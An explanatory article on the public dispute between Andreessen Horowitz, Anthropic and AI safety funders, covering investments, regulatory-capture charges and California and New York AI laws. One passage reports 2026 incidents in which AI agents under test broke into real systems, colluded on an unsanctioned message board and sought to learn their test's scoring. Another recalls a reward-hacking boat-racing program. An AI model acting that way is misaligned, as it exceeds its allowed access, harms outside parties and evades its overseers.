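# Andreessen Horowitz's dispute with Anthropic and AI safety groups

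## The two sides and what each has at stake

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an American venture capital firm, which raises money from large investors and buys stakes in young companies. Since 2023 its partners have argued in public with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and with AI safety groups, the nonprofits, researchers and campaigners who want rules or research to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The partners say that warnings about AI are exaggerated and lead to laws that protect large companies from startups. Their opponents say that a16z misdescribes the laws and the research, and spends money on politics to keep its investments unregulated. Each side accuses the other of presenting a commercial interest as a public one, so what each owns is relevant to the dispute.

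Much of the argument is about regulatory capture, in which rules made in the public's name come to serve the companies they regulate, often by keeping out competitors. Preemption, another recurring term, means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

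### Andreessen Horowitz

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009 with a fund of $300 million. The firm took in over 18 percent of all the money US venture funds raised in 2025. In January 2026 it raised another $15 billion, bringing the total it manages to more than $90 billion. These figures come from Not Boring's *a16z*, an admiring newsletter profile whose author discloses that he once advised the firm's crypto arm and that Andreessen has money in his fund. The firm raised more in August 2026. George and Raghuram (2026) announced in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* that its fifth fund for later-stage companies had reached $8.5 billion, and wrote that they saw "no upper bound on the demand to turn compute into business outcomes." A separate $1.1 billion fund, described in *a16z has raised $1.1bn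 to invest in the physical layer of AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), will invest in chips, memory, data centers and robotics.

The firm is a main backer of Mistral, a French AI model developer, and in 2025 it led the $2 billion first funding round for Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. It also backed the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs, the coding tool Cursor, and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. In 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* put the value of the two deals to the firm at over $8 billion.

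Several of these companies depend on open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Mistral releases many of its models this way. A startup that builds on an open model does not have to pay OpenAI or Anthropic for every use, and it cannot lose access if one of them changes its terms. Some proposed rules would be especially hard for developers of open models to meet, because they cannot control what others do with the weights after publishing them. A firm that has invested in hundreds of startups therefore has a clear financial reason to oppose such rules, whatever it thinks of the risks.

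But a16z, which lobbies in the name of startups, also owns stakes in large companies. Not Boring's list of its most valuable private holdings includes OpenAI, SpaceX and Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The data firm Databricks alone made up 23 percent of the net value of all its funds. OpenAI and xAI are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models, so a law aimed at frontier developers affects them directly.

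The firm's critics point to other investments. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026), Johnston, writing for the watchdog group The Midas Project, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments, including companion apps that he links to suicide, a network of fake social media accounts that post advertising, and gambling platforms. Johnston chose the 18 for their notoriety from a portfolio of more than a thousand companies, so they aren't representative. But they do show that the firm's exposure to regulation extends to ordinary consumer protection, which has little to do with whether advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

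### What a16z said it wanted

Andreessen set out the firm's position in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World." He compared the AI debate to Prohibition, which was backed by "Baptists," who sincerely wanted alcohol banned, and "bootleggers," who profited from the ban. The AI debate had both, he wrote, and the bootleggers tend to win. He dismissed the fear that AI would decide to kill people as a category error because, he argued, software has no wants. He called for large AI companies and startups to be free to build as fast as they can, with no government protection for the large companies from competitors. He also wanted open models to spread without restriction and the West to outpace China. That month Martin Casado, the partner who leads the firm's AI infrastructure investing, discussed the same theme with Andreessen on video from a Washington hotel room. Casado was in the city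 to meet regulators, The Information reported, and called the backlash against AI "absolutely shocking."

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto," which Andreessen published in October 2023, is broader and angrier. He credits technology with nearly all material progress and says any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. His list of enemies, most of them ideas, includes "existential risk," "trust and safety" and "tech ethics," as well as monopolies and regulatory capture.

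Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published their political program, *The Little Tech Agenda*, in July 2024. They defined "Little Tech" as technology startups, in contrast to the large incumbents, and called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They argued that once a startup comes to dominate its market, it tries to keep its position by drawing the government into its defense, which results in "a wall of laws and regulations" that new companies cannot climb. When this happens in enough markets, they argued, the economy stagnates. As evidence, they cited slower US productivity growth since the 1970s than before, despite computers and the internet. (Economists have proposed many other causes, and the slowdown alone does not show that regulation is responsible.) They concluded that the firm would support politicians who support Little Tech and oppose those who oppose it, regardless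 of party or any other issue.

These texts contain two independent arguments. The first is that AI is safe and useful enough that delay does more harm than haste. The second is that regulation protects incumbents. A reader who thinks the dangers are real might still accept the second argument, because a rule can reduce a real risk and also entrench the companies that can afford to comply with it. A reader might also reject the second argument for a particular bill if that bill exempts small companies.

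### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements over AI safety. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, who became chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who became president. The founders believe that advanced AI could threaten human survival, yet they build it. The company defended this choice in "Core Views on AI Safety" in 2023, arguing that powerful AI is probably coming whether or not Anthropic takes part, that much safety research requires the most capable models, and that a developer at the frontier has more influence over how the industry and governments behave.

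Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying it wanted to do more testing and avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude went on sale in March 2023. Since then Anthropic has competed hard while asking lawmakers to regulate companies like itself. To a16z's partners, this looks like a leading company trying to stop others from catching up. Some safety campaigners have protested against Anthropic for building the technology at all.

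Anthropic's early money came largely from people close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gives heavily to research on existential risk, led the first round of $124 million in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz joined it. In 2022 the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then the movement's best-known donor, invested about $500 million. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the stake. Anthropic also has personal ties to EA through Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the largest EA-aligned funder and has worked at Anthropic since 2025. Amodei told *Wired* that year that she does not identify with the EA label.

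By the end of 2026, these early backers were only a few of those with money at stake in Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day (Hof, *Anthropic goes public*, 2026), and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, valued the company at $1.6 trillion at the end of the week. Menlo and Lightspeed are venture capital firms that compete with a16z. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, valued the combined stakes of those two companies, the largest outside owners, at over $300 billion. He noted that both rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI. The founders and early employees also have fortunes that depend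 on the share price (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic is the kind of incumbent that *The Little Tech Agenda* warns about. It keeps its weights private and sells access, so cheap open models undercut its prices, and a rule that burdened those models would help it commercially. But a general slowdown in frontier training would hurt it more than almost anyone.

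### The effective altruist funders

The largest donor in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose Facebook fortune supplies most of its money. It gave away more than $4 billion in its first decade or so, most of it to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Hundreds of millions went to reducing risks from AI. Tallinn separately funds many of the same AI safety groups.

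Some of the recipients do technical research, such as Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to deceive their operators. Others are policy institutes, such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for technology specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies, which a16z's allies regard as buying influence. Other recipients run training programs for young researchers or draft and promote bills. These groups disagree over whether to slow AI down and whether to trust Anthropic. Not all the safety money comes from EA sources. The Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 call for a six-month pause, got most of its endowment from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin.

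The funders' stake is mostly in AI safety as a cause. But Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the main funders, were also among Anthropic's first investors, so they stood to gain from its success. That is a real conflict of interest, though it falls well short of showing that the groups they fund take direction from Anthropic, which several of those groups criticize.

### Where the sides overlap

The two sides have done business with each other for years. Andreessen joined the board of Facebook, where Moskovitz made his fortune, in 2008, and a16z invested in Asana, the software firm Moskovitz founded next. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, now an a16z holding, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Cursor and OpenRouter, the source of a16z's $8 billion gain, built their businesses partly on giving customers access to Claude. Anthropic in turn agreed in May 2026 to rent a data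 center from xAI.

Anjney Midha is the most direct link between Anthropic and a16z. He was a founding investor in Anthropic and later became a general partner at a16z, where he led its investments in frontier AI. He has since left to run his own company, AMP, and sits on the boards of Mistral and OpenRouter. According to the notes to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of the 22 venture capitalists Anthropic approached in its early days turned it down.

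It is unclear whether a16z itself ever held Anthropic shares. Midha made his early investment before he joined the firm, and nothing in the podcast's notes connects the $300 million to a16z. Andreessen Horowitz's published list of investments omits companies that have not permitted disclosure, so absence from it would prove nothing. Better evidence comes from Not Boring's January 2026 list of the ten companies, among the fifteen most valuable private ones, in which a16z had invested. Anthropic easily belonged among the fifteen by then but is not on the list, so a substantial direct stake at that date is unlikely. a16z could still have held a small stake or acquired one later. In May 2026 Anthropic bought Stainless, a startup whose 2024 funding round a16z had led, on undisclosed terms. If Anthropic paid in stock, a16z would have become a shareholder.

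Horowitz takes Anthropic seriously. On the *All-In* podcast of October 17, 2026, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic could disrupt almost any stock investor's portfolio. The account comes from *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI Bubble Burst?"), a Chinese article by Bao (鲍) with an AI-assisted translation of the episode, so Horowitz's exact English words may differ. He was explaining why he expected no shortage of buyers for the two companies' shares. He did not single out a16z's own investments, but software startups are obvious candidates for disruption. He also said that none of the preconditions for AI improving itself out of human control had been met. He and Anthropic's founders agree that the technology can overturn whole industries, but they disagree about whether it can escape its makers' control.

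### The quarrel in outline

- June 2023: Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World."
- October 2023: "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed.
- July 2024: Andreessen and Horowitz issued *The Little Tech Agenda* and, days later, backed Donald Trump for president.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that a16z had fought.
- July 2025: the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed freeze on state AI laws.
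- August 2025: a16z and OpenAI's president funded Leading the Future, a super PAC network that backs candidates who favor light AI regulation.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53, a narrower safety law that Anthropic had endorsed.
- October 2025: David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear, after an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark.
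- December 2025: President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.
- February 2026: Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a rival network that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.
- November 2026: Americans voted in the midterm elections, and Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks later.

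## The charge that Anthropic uses fear to capture regulation

### Baptists and bootleggers

When Andreessen compared AI regulation to Prohibition in June 2023, he borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 theory of "Baptists and bootleggers". Yandle's example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales. Bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competition one day a week, and the Baptists' moral case gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, applied the theory to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license developers of advanced AI. The magazine allowed that Altman's appeal might be altruistic, but said it could still protect OpenAI from later competitors.

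The theory doesn't require the two groups to conspire or even meet, and it doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong, since alcohol did ruin families. Andreessen's version is harsher. In the passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023), he calls the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators" who end up with regulatory capture and a cartel. The following month, Confino's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (2023) described a podcast in which he expanded on this. Big companies, Andreessen said, want a market that nobody can enter without "fleets of lawyers," and protection from open-source software as well as from startups. He cited as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking law, which he said lawyers and lobbyists had helped to write and which left the biggest banks as dominant as before.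 When Confino asked a16z which big AI companies he meant, a spokesperson declined to give examples.

In mid-2023 the charge most obviously fit OpenAI, in which a16z holds a stake. By 2025 it had settled on Anthropic. The "Baptists and bootleggers" theory fits Anthropic awkwardly, because its founders would have to be both the sincere believers in regulation and the people who seek to profit from it.

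### The exchange of October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, prompted the charge by publishing a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He described a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. People who turn the light on AI today, he wrote, find "a real and mysterious creature." He pointed out that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs than its predecessors of recognizing what it was. He also recalled a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI rewarded a program for its score in a boat-racing game. The program drove in circles, repeatedly hitting the same high-scoring target and setting the boat on fire, and never finished the race. Clark thought language models had the same flaw, and they were starting to write some of the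 code for their successors.

Despite his talk of creatures, he proposed little legislation. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, users' mental health and misbehaving AI systems. But he also wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things," a remark that suited his critics well.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser and has never been an a16z partner, answered the next day on X. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and calling it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Andreessen endorsed the post. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had left a16z in 2024, joined in, accusing safety groups of trying to pass laws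 for the whole country through California.

Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on so much, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a reply quoted by Gizmodo, he added that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and taught it the importance of a single federal standard. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, owns part of it. Sacks responded by accusing Hoffman of funding dirty tricks against President Trump, an exchange recounted in Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

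In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) responded more directly. He wrote that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic customers, so harming them would make no sense. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a rule could spare those customers and still hurt the startups that compete with Claude.

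Sacks's post packs several claims into two sentences. For the charge to hold as he made it, all of these have to be true:

1. Anthropic's warnings overstate the danger.
2. The rules it supports burden startups more than large companies.
3. Anthropic is a main cause of those rules and gains from them.

### Whether the warnings are overstated

Martin Casado, a16z's infrastructure partner, makes the firm's best case on this point in *a16z partner Martin Casado: Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024). He proposed that governments regulate only "marginal risk," meaning a new class of risk that a technology introduces and that existing policy cannot handle. Early internet worms posed such a risk, he wrote, and security policy rightly changed in response. He argued that AI did not yet meet this standard, because discussion of its marginal risks still rested on research questions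 and hypotheticals. He also cited two false alarms. Many people thought GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, was too dangerous to release, but he wrote that far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. Others predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, and he had not seen one meaningful case.

This is a reasonable standard, and Casado's side had the better case under it in December 2024. It is useful because evidence can change the answer, and new evidence appeared in 2026.

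In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during similar tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real,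 but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

By Casado's definition this looks like a marginal risk, at least in cybersecurity, because internet worms did what they were written to do, while nobody at either company had told this software to attack a real target. Casado could still answer that computer-crime law already covers break-ins and that the remedy is better containment. That would be fair but incomplete, since outsiders can judge the containment only if they hear about the failures.

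Anthropic's handling of the incidents also counts against the charge that its strategy is built on fear, because a company that wanted to frighten legislators would be unlikely to play down its most frightening story. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, that includes this episode.

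Clark's fears, however, extend well beyond break-ins to systems that design their own successors and escape human control. The incidents of 2026 do not establish that danger. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they would put more effort into making society resilient. Someone who agrees with them can find Clark's talk of a creature overwrought and still want companies to report break-ins. The charge of exaggeration is therefore arguable for the largest forecasts, but it fails for the more limited dangers on which the laws in question rest.

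### Whom the rules burden

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. The law does not require a license or let the state block a model.

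Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, with the same revenue threshold. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027.

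Consider what these laws would mean for a startup of twenty people that takes an open model with 400 billion weights and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on specialized material. Say the material is legal documents amounting to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. A standard estimate allows six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 operations.

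That is about 1/400,000 of the threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used, so the size of the original model makes no difference, and the startup has no obligations to the state under this law. If its revenue were $5 million, that would also be only one hundredth of the $500 million revenue threshold in both states.

Amodei slightly overstates the exemption. A company that trained a model above 10^26 operations while earning less than $500 million would be exempt from the safety plan and the fines, but it would still have to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Such a company would have spent tens of millions of dollars or more on computing alone, so it would not fit most people's idea of a startup.

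Other objections are stronger than the one Sacks made. Compliance costs are partly fixed, so they weigh more on a developer that has just crossed the $500 million threshold than on Google. A startup selling across the country may also face many state AI laws on other subjects, some with no exemption for small companies. Casado was already complaining in 2024 about hundreds of AI bills in statehouses. That burden is real, but it comes from the other bills. The claim that the rules fall hardest on startups is false for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

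### Anthropic's part in the rules, and its gains

Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, according to Nolan. In an October 2026 reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that the company "played a key role" in SB 53 and other state laws, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. So Sacks was right that Anthropic helped bring about state regulation. His claim that it was "principally responsible" is harder to support, because Casado had counted those hundreds of bills nine months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

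SB 53 gave Anthropic a small commercial advantage over other large developers. The company already published the kind of safety plan the law requires, so it had less to change than a rival that had published nothing. But the law also hurt the company politically. According to Axios' *New AI battle*, Anthropic's regulatory efforts might attract safety-minded researchers but would not help it in Trump's Washington. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that by December 2025 Amodei was meeting officials and senators to mend relations with the White House. SB 53 was only one cause of the trouble, as Amodei had also supported Kamala Harris for president and criticized the administration's policy on chip exports.

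Andreessen had an older reason to suspect an alliance between government and large AI companies. In a December 2024 podcast, he said Biden administration officials had told his team not to fund AI startups because the government meant to confine the technology to a few large companies under its control. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative watchdog, quotes him as saying startups were "not going to be allowed to exist." Sacks later tied this to Anthropic because it had hired members of Biden's AI team. Amodei replied that Anthropic hires from both parties and has former Trump officials on its advisory council.

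The evidence for the conversation is Andreessen's own account, and the administration's published policy conflicts with what he says officials told him. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to promote competition, and in July 2024 his Commerce Department recommended against restricting open models. Officials may well have been blunter in private. But even if they said what Andreessen remembers, the fact that Anthropic later hired some of Biden's staff does not show that it had asked for the policy they described.

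Anthropic itself was the target when a government took control of who could use an AI model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. In a statement carried by The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, the company said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Both advocates and opponents of AI regulation attacked the order, according to Reuters' *US order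 cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026).

It is hard to believe that Anthropic had captured a regulator that could order its best products switched off on a Friday evening. But the order does lend weight to a16z's general distrust of licensing, since it shows how much harm an official can do with a letter. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order came only two days after Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party."

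### The leaked draft bill

The strongest evidence that Anthropic would bend regulation toward its own interests came from a draft federal bill, and safety advocates emphasized it more than anyone else did. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had been quietly showing the draft to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The 37-page draft does not name Anthropic, and Rijo treated its origin as unverified, but Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own by promising to revise it.

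The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and submit to outside evaluation every 180 days. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Calvin observed that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

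In exchange, the draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, while sparing state laws on subjects such as child safety. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would override mostly the same laws, but Hashim complains that Anthropic's draft offers less in return. Evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the developer could also pay its evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz was not convinced that the draft was better than passing nothing.

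Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough." Amodei later conceded the company could have handled the bill better.

The draft would do more for Anthropic than SB 53 did, because it would protect the company from the government. OpenAI, Google and xAI would get the same protection, which is not the benefit Sacks described. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that a capricious administration had targeted, which is easy to believe after the events of June. The draft's compute threshold does affect startups. It is set at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. If the startup's open model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the new threshold. Under the definition Rijo reports, someone could argue that whoever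 fine-tunes such a model has "trained" a frontier model. The bill's $500 million revenue test would keep the startup out of the stricter tier, but a16z has reason to worry about drafting this loose.

### Motive and effect

Sacks has retreated from part of the charge. On the *All-In* podcast in March 2026, he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. In remarks quoted by MRC Free Speech America, he said it was still "a form of regulatory capture" because the rules would keep new entrants from competing with large companies.

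The concession matters because "fear-mongering" is an accusation about motive. If Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings, they may be mistaken, but they are not running a scheme. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate spin to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it." That is one reporter's impression, but the founders did hold back the first Claude when releasing it would have been profitable, and they backed SB 53 when doing so was unpopular in Washington. They can still be criticized even if they are sincere. Liron Shapira, a safety commentator Albergotti cited, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway.

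The part of the charge that survives is about the effects of regulation, which depend on the text of each rule. Sacks said in March that Anthropic wanted developers to seek Washington's permission before releasing a model. SB 53 requires no permission, and under the leaked draft the government would have to go to court to stop a release. The mandatory testing that Amodei called for in June is closer to a permission requirement. By August Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," after the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei replied, as Fortune (2026) reported, that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see every regulation as capture, while people "outside of this bubble" see a check on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. He is right, but that leaves open whether a testing requirement would lead to capture or check corporate power. The answer would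 depend largely on who has to take the test and who pays for it.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir who runs the venture firm 8VC, made the argument about effects in Austin in September 2026. He called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of an oligopoly that would control policy together with the government. He mainly objected to people close to the two companies funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* also quotes him as "proud to be an investor in Anthropic." If the rules did create an oligopoly, his Anthropic shares would rise, so he was arguing against one of his own investments, though he has many others in younger companies that an oligopoly would hurt.

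## The charge that a16z misleads the public and lawmakers

Opponents of a16z accuse the firm of misleading the public to keep AI unregulated, much as Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get it regulated. Some opponents call everything they object to a lie, which lumps together several kinds of conduct.

In a narrow sense, misinformation is a statement that was false when the speaker made it and that anyone could have checked, for instance against the text of a bill. It is a lie only if the speaker knew it was false, which outsiders can seldom prove. A forecast, such as a prediction that a law will drive startups abroad, can turn out wrong without being misinformation. A one-sided summary contains only true statements but omits others that would change the listener's mind. Hiding who is speaking or who is paying deceives the audience even if every word is true.

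### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. For a June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) set out the bill's terms. The bill applied to developers of "covered models," those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26.

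The bill would have placed much heavier requirements on developers than SB 53. Before training a model it covered, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, and outside audits would have begun in 2028. The attorney general could have sought 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

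### Prison for developers

a16z made its case in an interview with Anjney Midha, the partner who had been a founding investor in Anthropic. The firm's introduction to Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published on June 19, describes the criminal provision fairly well: a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the state could go to jail for perjury. Midha went much further. He said the bill imposed criminal liability on developers for what other people did with their models, and that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin." He also said developers had to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the listed hazards.

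Those statements about the bill were false. Developers could be prosecuted for lying to the state, but not simply because a user misused their model. The bill required "reasonable assurance," and Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the text at the time said this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." Midha may have been thinking of an exemption in the California Legislature's earlier draft, which spared developers some duties if they could rule out hazardous capabilities with a margin for safety. But developers did not have to claim the exemption. a16z had some warning, because Wiener (2024) had already called the prison claim "baseless" in a letter on May 20.

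Wiener (2024) replied to the firm directly on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, writing that "good faith mistakes are not perjury." He called a16z's wording misleading, but the worst statement he quoted came from the startup incubator Y Combinator, which said developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse.

The firm made a better argument in an August 2 letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He conceded that perjury requires willful conduct, but objected that executives would have to swear to judgments about future risks. He argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. A startup critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* likewise thought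 perjury suited statements about the past better than predictions. The objection was defensible, and Anthropic also wanted the perjury language removed. In August the legislature replaced it with civil penalties, which removed the threat of prison.

Wiener made a false statement of his own in the July letter. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe then occurred. At that point the bill let the state seek penalties before any harm occurred, which was one of Anthropic's main complaints about it.

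### Harm to startups

Wiener responded that the bill did not cover startups, because it applied only to models costing more than $100 million. a16z replied that some AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over that amount to train models. Both had a point, since the threshold excluded most startups but the bill did not exempt young companies.

The August letter then said that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. But the bill defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold, which the letter quotes one paragraph later. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says a16z misconstrued this definition. The twenty-person startup in the earlier example would have fallen short of the threshold by a factor of 125,000.

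Andreessen Horowitz misapplied the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. As evidence that the law would soon apply to startups, the firm wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded it. But the models' totals were for training from scratch, for which the threshold was more than three times as high. The lower threshold applied only to further work on a model that was already covered, and no covered models were on the market.

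a16z did find one real gap. The fine-tuning rule had a computing threshold but no minimum cost, and the Frontier Model Division could change the threshold from 2027. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at the threshold would have cost about $30 million at first and less each year as chips improved. The final bill closed the gap by adding a $10 million minimum.

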